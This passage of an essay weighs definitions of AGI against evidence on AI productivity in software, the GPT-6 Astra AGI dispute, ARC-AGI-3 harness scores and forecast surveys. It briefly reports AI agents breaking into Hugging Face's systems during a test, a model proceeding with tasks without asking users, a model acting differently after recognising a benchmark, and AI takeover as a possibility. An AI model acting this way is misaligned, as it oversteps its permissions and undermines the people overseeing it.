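However, the game leaves out most of what Cotra and Lee disagree about. A model can place a drill precisely with one line of code, so it doesn't have to handle physical equipment, and the interface reports whether each machine is working. The benchmark does test long-term planning and coordination of many machines, which AIs would need to run their own infrastructure, but a model that built a huge virtual factory might still be unable to repair a real pump.

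### Weighing the proposal

Under Cotra's definition, AI gets credit for solving problems in ways no human worker would. For example, Lee suggests cheap robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A robot that struggled with the existing knobs might fail a test of whether it could take over a mechanic's job, but the redesign would count as a success under Cotra's definition because the machines would still get repaired.

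It is also hard to claim that AI has met the definition when it hasn't. People could disagree in good faith about whether Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI, but nobody could seriously argue that it was able to mine quartz and build power stations after everyone died. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner argues that the term confuses people because AI now meets some definitions of AGI while falling far short of others. She lists specific milestones that people could discuss instead, including self-sufficient AI. She also likes concrete outcomes such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

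The definition would be harder to apply near the threshold. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do a few tasks. It might then be unclear whether those people were essential or just convenient, and nobody would want to test this by removing them all.

A more serious weakness is that the milestone comes late. AI could transform science or replace most office workers while people still repaired the power stations. Cotra herself thinks AI might be able to take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking safety measures. The test also can't distinguish between current models, because they all fail it.

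When AI does pass, it may be unclear whether the AI became more capable or just got more robots. Suppose two worlds have the same AI models, but one has 10 million robots and the other has 10,000. Perhaps only the first would have a self-sufficient AI population, even though the AI is equally capable in both. That difference makes sense if you want to know whether the AI could survive without people, but not if you want to know how intelligent it is. Buterin's version is better for measuring intelligence, though somebody has to estimate what the AI could do with bodies it doesn't have.

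The definition also ignores work that matters only because people exist. A self-sufficient AI population wouldn't need teachers, nurses or marriage counsellors, so it could pass without being any good at those jobs. An AI could also be an excellent teacher for decades before robots could run a chip factory. The alien judge could count how many patients survived an operation or how many babies reached their first birthday, but it couldn't tell whether a lesson had made a child curious or a nurse had been kind. A measure that included such work would still need human judges.

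## What firms and economies produce with AI

AI that needs no people may be decades away, but researchers can already measure how much more people produce with AI. A profit test tracks one agent's bank balance, and in a removal test, researchers ask what would happen if the people disappeared. Measures of a whole firm or economy count what people and machines produce together, without separating their contributions.

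### Transformative AI and 10% growth

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Thousands of narrow systems that remade farming, medicine and transport would meet this definition even if none of them had general capability, but an AGI that nobody put to work would not. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek use the same standard in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, and think the coming change may be the most consequential since the Industrial Revolution.

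It is hard to know in advance what would count as comparable, so some researchers use a growth threshold instead, such as output rising by 10% a year. An economy that produces 100 units today will produce 122 in a decade if it grows by 2% a year, and 259 if it grows by 10%. The threshold makes most sense for the world as a whole, because a single country can grow that fast by catching up, as China did for about three decades, largely with technology that other countries already had.

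The two definitions can lead to different answers. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, which would fail a 10% test, but it changed the world because it continued for decades. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 3% for a century, the economy would end up more than two and a half times as large as it would have been otherwise. That could easily satisfy Karnofsky's definition without growth ever reaching 10%.

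### From lines of code to downloads

Software is a good place to look for AI's early effects, because programmers adopted it quickly and leave a record of each stage of their work. They save a set of changes as a commit, submit commits for review in a pull request, and eventually package the software as a numbered release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a developer from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. Comparing adopters with other developers in the same year would have been less reliable,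 since many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The increase therefore shrinks from 180% for commits to 30% for releases, and it shrinks further once the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues also tracked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially on the Apple and Chrome stores, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The data don't show whether these apps are bad or people haven't found them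 yet.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a big project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching on recent activity and by running the same analysis on non-AI tools, but neither check replaces a randomised trial. They also had little data on private projects and none on programs that companies write for their own use. The number of releases is also a crude measure of output, because a team that releases monthly will make 12 releases a year however much each one contains.

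Other studies also find that AI writes a lot of code without adding nearly as much output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (small units of code) in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Both can be true if most of the AI's code replaces code people would have written anyway.

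Even a real rise in output may have started before AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds that software packages created since ChatGPT's release averaged 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages created in 2014. But the average had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company hit its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

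AI didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months, to remove company-wide trends. In their main estimate, AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the company's April 2026 level of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and kept rising as they used it more.

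A target like this is easy to game, since anyone can double their pull requests by splitting each one in half. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that splitting didn't produce the gain, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of it.

The company gave up some human checking to gain this speed. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality probably did not collapse suddenly, but the reversal rate wouldn't show whether the code was slowly becoming harder to maintain.

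He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The study tracks work only as far as the merged pull request, so it contains no evidence on whether customers got a better product or the company earned more money.

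### The step that AI doesn't speed up

Economists use the term "weak links" for the idea that the slowest essential step limits the output of the whole process. Suppose a software team has three programmers and one reviewer, each working 40 hours a week. A feature takes 30 hours to write and 10 hours to review, so the team finishes four a week. If an AI tool cuts the writing time to three hours, the team still finishes four a week, because the reviewer has time to review only four.

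| | Features written | Features finished |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 a week | 4 a week |
| With AI, same roles | Up to 40 a week | 4 a week |
| With AI, everyone also reviews | 12 a week | 12 a week |
| With instant writing, everyone reviews | 16 a week | 16 a week |

If nobody changes roles, the programmers can write ten times as much code, but the team will still finish only four features because the reviewer has no more time than before. If everyone writes and reviews, each feature takes 13 hours of work, so the team can finish about 12 in its 160 hours. However good AI becomes at writing code, the team can't finish more than 16 features unless review also gets faster.

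Real teams have a little more flexibility. For example, a reviewer can skim. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs must always go together in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If both inputs carry equal weight and start at 1, this gives

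output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the code arriving from the earlier stage and H is the human effort spent on it. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by about 26%, and even an infinite supply of code could hardly do better.

This limit disappears if AI can also do the human part. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided some of the bottleneck by giving reviews to AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. Once AI has automated every task essential for growth, output rises in proportion to computing power and labour, even if people still do some non-essential work. So growth might stay low while AI masters most tasks, then speed up when it masters the last essential one. Checking the machines' work could be among the last essential tasks that AI masters. *Some Simple Economics of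 AGI*, as described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, concludes that people's ability to benefit from a machine-run economy will depend on how well they can verify what the machines do.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Moving programmers into review is a small reorganisation compared with the one electricity required. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts near the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand where a belt could reach them, often on several floors. Many of the first factory owners to buy an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained fairly little.

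The larger gains came decades later, when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. But the change required new buildings and engineers who knew how to design them, and few owners wanted to demolish a factory that still made money. During those decades, factory output was a poor guide to what electric motors could do.

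Data from He and colleagues may show a similar pattern. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase wasn't statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern technology, so the difference may not be due to age.

Software firms can probably reorganise faster than factories could, because they don't have to alter buildings. AI can also help with its own adoption, for instance by rewriting old code, whereas a motor couldn't help redesign a factory. A hospital or a bank would probably take longer than a software company with an unlimited AI budget, because mistakes there are more dangerous and regulators have to approve many changes.

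### Is AGI a milestone?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because reaching it would not by itself change much. Everyone could see when the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the atomic bomb affected the world almost immediately. With AGI, they expect no obvious moment of success and no immediate effect. Companies would still have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise, and governments would have to write new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity.

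Narayanan and Kapoor say definitions of AGI are confused because people care about what it might do to the world but try to define it by the properties of a machine, which are only loosely connected to those effects. They conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

The developer studies support the claim that there is a delay between doing tasks faster and producing more, but they don't show that the delay must last decades. The company in He and colleagues' study changed how it reviewed code within months of setting its target.

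Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they claim that an announcement of AGI would have no implications for safety. Slow adoption delays benefits that depend on employers and regulators, but an attack doesn't need their cooperation. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be a test. It would therefore be useful to know when a machine becomes capable of such attacks, even if it has no effect on economic growth.

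### When agents can work together

In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give a different reason why capable AI might leave the economy looking much the same. They argue that most benchmarks test one agent at a time, while competition in an economy is between organisations. AI's effect on the economy therefore depends on how well agents work together as well as how skilled each one is.

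The technical version, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), gives an example in which a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. Making a product takes both skills, so the model combines the scores using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. Each specialist alone gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so it scores 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would get a 3, which is higher than either specialist but lower than the team.

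Real people may complement one another in a similar way. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the DeepMind group tested 100 people in six fields, and that pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so another copy often adds labour but no new skill.

Imas and colleagues use a separate score, c, for coordination, which includes sharing information and pursuing the same goal. It determines how large a firm can become before extra members get in one another's way. In their example, the best size is

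1.75/(1 − c) − 1

If c is 0.75, as it is for the coders and writers, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is about 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. If c is above 1, adding workers always raises output per worker, so a firm can keep growing until it runs out of customers.

They describe four kinds of AI by their skill at tasks and their ability to coordinate. "Minimal AGI" at least matches the average person at both. "Supercompetent" AI beats everyone at the tasks but doesn't coordinate well enough to cross the threshold of 1. "Supercooperative" AI crosses the threshold but doesn't beat the best human at every task. "Artificial superintelligence" crosses the threshold and beats everyone at the tasks.

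With minimal AGI, all 14 people in the example keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because the AI's output lowers prices. Supercompetent AI makes each firm more productive without making it much larger. The economy changes most with supercooperative AI, when a single giant AI firm takes over the largest market. Two economies whose AIs have almost the same skills could therefore look very different.

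Reasonable evidence suggests that today's agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite research in which groups of language models failed 41% to 87% of their tasks, partly because information was lost when one agent handed work to another. Infobae reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on an open mathematical problem for 88 hours, and that its researcher Noam Brown wouldn't give the number of agents even 10% of the credit. The Hugging Face attack is a partial counterexample, since the agents divided up the work, but they had a narrow goal and quickly found out whether each attempt had succeeded, conditions that are rare in running a company.

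However, nobody has measured c for a real AI, so nobody knows how close it is to 1. Imas and colleagues present their results as scenarios rather than forecasts, and call the formula in the example "a little 'ad hoc'". Their model also compares economies that have already finished adjusting, so a "sudden" change means that a small improvement in AI causes a large change in who does the work, not that the change happens quickly.

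Their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore mainly about whether existing firms have to adapt before AI can transform the economy. If they do, the change will probably be slow. But if new firms made up entirely of AI can undercut the old ones, it doesn't matter whether the old firms learn to use AI. The new firms wouldn't have to retrain anybody, though they would still need customers, computer chips and permission to operate.

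### Three explanations for low output

Low output might mean that AI is less capable than its test scores suggest, that firms have been slow to use it, or that the statistics miss much of what it produces.

The economist Robin Hanson favours the first explanation. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that AI has made little difference to most jobs outside mathematics and coding. Even in coding, he points out, the total wages paid to programmers have not noticeably risen, though economists would expect them to if AI had made programmers much more productive. But in Imas and colleagues' example, AI raises total output while lowering specialists' wages, because the specialists' skills are no longer scarce. A flat wage bill could therefore mean that AI isn't helping programmers much, or that it has begun to replace them.

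A trial could distinguish the effects of limited capability from those of slow deployment. A large company could keep some randomly chosen teams on one AI model for two years and give other teams every new model. If the first group's output kept rising, the original model must have been capable of more than the teams were first using it for. If only the second group improved, the original model's capability was the limit. He and colleagues found that AI's effect grew from 51% three months after adoption to 99% after nine, which suggests that people were learning to use it. But the models also improved over those months, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

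Imas expects the effects of AI to show up in wages before they show up in employment or market structure. According to Infobae, an Anthropic survey of 58 business customers in the US found that only two had eliminated a job because of AI, but two-thirds had slowed their hiring. Infobae also cites studies in which employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 7.7% to 19%, though AI may not have been the cause.

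Economic statistics can miss the benefits of AI-written software. If a hairdresser who pays £500 a year for booking software has an AI write a replacement for £20, her recorded spending on software falls by £480, even though she has the same service as before. The replacement won't appear in app store download counts either. Researchers could look for these hidden benefits by asking people what they use AI-written software for, how much time it saves and how much they would pay to keep it.

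A different experiment could explain why so many new apps have no users. Researchers could give a random sample of these apps to people who need that kind of program and check a month later how many still used them. If most people had kept the apps, the apps were useful but hard to find. If most had deleted them, AI had made it easier to produce software, but not software that people want.

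## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days of the release, two technology executives announced that AGI had arrived, although AI can take years to change what firms and economies produce. People then disagreed about whether the model was AGI, often while accepting the same test results.

### Two announcements

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that when reporters pressed Brockman, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he had said more vaguely that he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one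 to "cross most people's AGI threshold", without specifying where that threshold was.

OpenAI made no such claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

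On 6 September Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*, he added that 400,000 of the chips used to run AI were "coming online next". In March he had based a similar claim on an app that might briefly make a billion dollars, but this time he gave no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that Gary Marcus complained within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Both executives' companies stand to gain if investors believe them. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a good reason to look for independent evidence.

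### More than 70 years of proposed tests

The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026. The paper compares the evidence on Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since the Turing test.

Several of the older tests need a robot, including making coffee in a stranger's house, earning a degree as a robot student, and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where a machine must solve problems with whatever objects are in the room. The list also includes Nilsson's employment test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which José Hernández-Orallo helped design, puts agents in automatically generated environments and can test very fast or very slow ones.

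The newer entries include METR's time horizon, Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, and GAIA, a benchmark of real-world tasks for agents. Other entries measure performance in robot control, Atari games, automated science and self-driving cars. The last entry is a list of ten very different tasks by Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

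Nobody had tried Astra on many of these tests. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society distinguishes direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. It concludes that the published evidence does not yet establish that Astra is AGI, but it warns against treating a missing test as a failed one.

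The conclusion is sound, but any model would have had difficulty getting a more favorable one. The AGI Society acknowledges that no test for AGI is generally accepted, so it is unclear what evidence would have been enough. A language model also can't attempt the coffee test unless it is connected to a robot.

Relying on earlier models is reasonable but risky, because a new model can usually but not always do what its predecessor could. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. A model might also pass the Lovelace Test without being especially creative, because engineers can't trace most of what a large neural network produces back to its design.

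The AGI Society is right to be stricter about an achievement by a different model. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and verify it. The proof may be good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have solved the problem.

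### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which Astra did have direct results. The benchmark puts an agent in a turn-based game it has never seen, with no instructions. The agent has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The human baseline in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* comes from about 500 members of the public, recruited without regard to their skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Suppose five people try a level. Three finish, in 20, 30 and 50 actions, and two give up. The baseline is 30, so a model that takes 25 actions beats it. A model that wins after 300 random moves has completed the level but has not learned it efficiently. Because the baseline excludes people who gave up, it is harder to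 beat than the typical participant's performance.

On launch day, ARC Prize published scores for Astra with two harnesses. Each game takes many separate requests to the model. With the Standard harness, only the notes the model saves carry over between requests. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

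The difference is as if two people were playing the same game, but one lost their memory every few moves and had to rely on a notebook. That player might have written down where a door is but not why they decided not to open it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

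The two famous scores come from different harnesses and different effort settings. At maximum effort, the two harnesses' scores differed by 36 points. Effort hardly affected the score with the adapter, but without it Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and was, oddly, higher with no reasoning than with a little. Testing at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

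Live Science reports that OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% in a draft and 99.9% on the live site. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, attributed this and other changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with slightly different settings to find the best score. Both scores are in ARC Prize's results, so OpenAI advertised the best of several runs rather than making up a number.

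Which harness is fairer depends on what you want to know. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. But the adapter seems closer to the conditions the human players had, since they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. It is also better for anyone who agrees with Burnell and colleagues that testers should assess the whole system people will use.

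Astra, running with the adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more exploration than people even when they could solve the games, and it acknowledges that the best models no longer do.

Critics also objected that OpenAI's rivals had no access to the adapter, according to Live Science. This objection is weaker now that another company's model has a similar score. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 79% with the Standard harness and 97.7% with a provider harness. The ranking of the two models depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Astra with the Standard harness and slightly behind with a provider harness.

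ARC Prize called Astra's results meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they cover only a small part of what people learn. They also measure only how much experience a model needs within the game and don't count its training.

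### The sceptics

Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That prediction could be tested, but a single failure would show that Astra isn't an AGI only if an AGI had to match people at everything. Most of the definitions in use, including OpenAI's, require success only at "most" tasks.

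Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects for a different reason: no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, so she doesn't think it is AGI. That seems a better reason to withhold judgment than to answer no. If the term has no settled meaning, neither Walsh nor Brockman can be right about Astra.

Three long-standing AI researchers gave Musser other answers in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI arrived with the first large language models. He separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. The early language models were general even though they did many things badly, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Ben Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Joscha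 Bach wants a system that learns much better than we do from far less reading.

These three could agree on all of Astra's results. Bach knows that the model can write software, and Agüera y Arcas knows that it needed a vast amount of text. They disagree about whether needing that much text should count against calling the model generally intelligent.

The consultancy Forrester classed Astra as AGI, using criteria it had published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra wrote its own programs to solve some ARC-AGI-3 games and learned as it played, but it lost what it had learned at the end of each run. Its collaboration was unreliable. Forrester concluded that Astra had just reached "competent" AGI, the first of four stages.

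Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria a year before it needed them. However, a system at this first stage only has to be effective "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, so a very good bookkeeping program might qualify. This standard leaves out the generality that most people expect of AGI, and much of the autonomy in Forrester's own definition.

The dispute was also about whether Astra was in fact much better than other models. According to Goldstuck, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below the 66 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a multi-step business process, OpenAI reported a rise from 18.1% to 41.4%. Both findings can be correct, because a model can improve greatly at operating a computer without improving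 much on average.

AutomationBench is also more relevant to the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it tests autonomous work. So is Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks on which Astra scored 59.3%. These scores are evidence that Astra can do a good deal of office work by itself. They don't show that it does the work better than people, and the tests leave out most of the jobs in the economy.

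### Is Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI?

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked the same question about Claude Fable 5.2 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, but he defined AGI first. He counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, since computer use is only one of their many tasks. His definition compares the AI with human experts but doesn't require it to hold a job.

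Mollick had early access to the model and gave it a varied set of projects. One was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. Fable 5.2 read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games, all on the first attempt.

He also told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps about local governments' parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties, produced a first issue, and wrote a marketing plan. Then it asked for permission to start sending public-records requests.

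Mollick worried that the model would take customers' money and give them poor value, so he stopped it there and asked for a demonstration instead. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. The model's estimate of its own chance of success was 20% to 40%. He suspects he could make a real attempt at the business by adding a few hours of human work a week.

An expert therefore approved of the plan, but nobody found out whether the business would make $20,000. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. According to thezvi, Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 ran the simulated vending machine in Vending-Bench poorly. It placed small orders, paid 40% more for stock and suspected that suppliers' failures were traps. It had recognised the benchmark, so it might be less cautious in a real business, but the result is still a reason not to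 assume that the plan would have worked.

The other projects had a different weakness. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it enjoyable. The first version was accurate but very dull, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. After more feedback, Fable produced a site that Mollick thinks would have taken people months to build, and he found no major errors in it.

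It also wrote an original research paper, which estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The model also didn't preregister its methods, although Mollick had asked it to, and no human has fully checked the paper's results.

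Mollick concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". Its remaining faults are mostly lapses of taste and judgement rather than simple errors. It could fix each problem in the Auden course within minutes once he pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them by itself.

"Almost" is a reasonable reading of these projects, but they are a small sample that Mollick chose. Unlike GDPval's graders, he knew that a machine had done the work, and he had no expert's version to compare it with. The education writer Stephen Downes found the demonstration convincing, but he explains in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that he couldn't afford to repeat any of it and was relying on Mollick's honesty.

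### Facts and definitions

If two sides would still disagree about AGI after accepting the same result for every possible test, they disagree about the definition. Agüera y Arcas and Bach would still disagree. Walsh might change his mind if Astra could do everything an eight-year-old can. Experiments could also settle whether Fable 5.2's business would have made money.

Some arguments involve both definitions and facts. A column in Infobae distinguishes AI that can do well-specified tasks under supervision from AI that an employer could leave to work alone. The columnist thinks Brockman probably meant the first, and that the evidence now supports him. The columnist considers the second unproven, and mentions that OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user. The definitional question is which of these should be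 called AGI, and the factual one is whether anyone can safely leave a model alone.

People also choose definitions for practical reasons. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra's release, answered no under four prominent definitions. He worries that if people call today's models AGI, they will conclude that AGI isn't a big deal and be unprepared for systems that can do almost everything a person can. His worry is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it isn't evidence about what any model can do.

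The table applies some of the definitions to Astra, or to Fable 5.2 in Mollick's case. Cells are empty where nobody appears to have run the test.

| Definition | Evidence available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities, at any level (Agüera y Arcas) | Language models can do many things that nobody directly trained them to do | Yes, since before Astra |
| "Competent" AGI (Forrester) | Built its own tools and learned within a game, but collaborates unreliably | Yes, barely |
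| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | 62.7% or 99.9% on unfamiliar games | Not established |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not established |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer (Mollick) | A few varied projects by Fable 5.2, which Mollick judged himself | Almost |
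| Matches a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | | |
| Eight of ten varied tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | | |
| Can do the jobs people ordinarily do (Nilsson) | | |
| Turns $100,000 into $1 million (Suleyman) | | |
| Could maintain and multiply itself without people (Cotra) | People still run the mines, power stations and chip factories | No |

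## How the definition moves the forecast date

People who expect the same machines can still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. The best evidence of how much wording matters comes from AI Impacts, which has asked AI researchers two very similar questions in four surveys since 2016. In every survey, the answers to the two questions were more than 50 years apart.

### Every task or every occupation

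*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. The survey asked 1,714 of them when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

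The researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. The dates were closer at 10% odds, with 2027 for every task and 2037 for full automation.

These dates are in a strange order. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. For example, if machines could wash the plates, scrub the pans, haul the deliveries and deal with whatever went wrong that night, they could do all of a kitchen porter's job.

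The same gap appears in every survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey, which 352 researchers answered. The latest survey drew 1,580 responses in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap | Wait for occupations relative to tasks |
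|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 times |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 times |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 times |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 times |

The gap between the forecast dates has nearly halved since 2022, but the wait until the date for tasks has shrunk by an even larger proportion. The choice of question therefore makes a bigger difference now, relative to that wait, than it did in 2022.

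*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that different participants answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Because the survey assigned the questions at random, the gap almost certainly comes from the questions rather than the participants.

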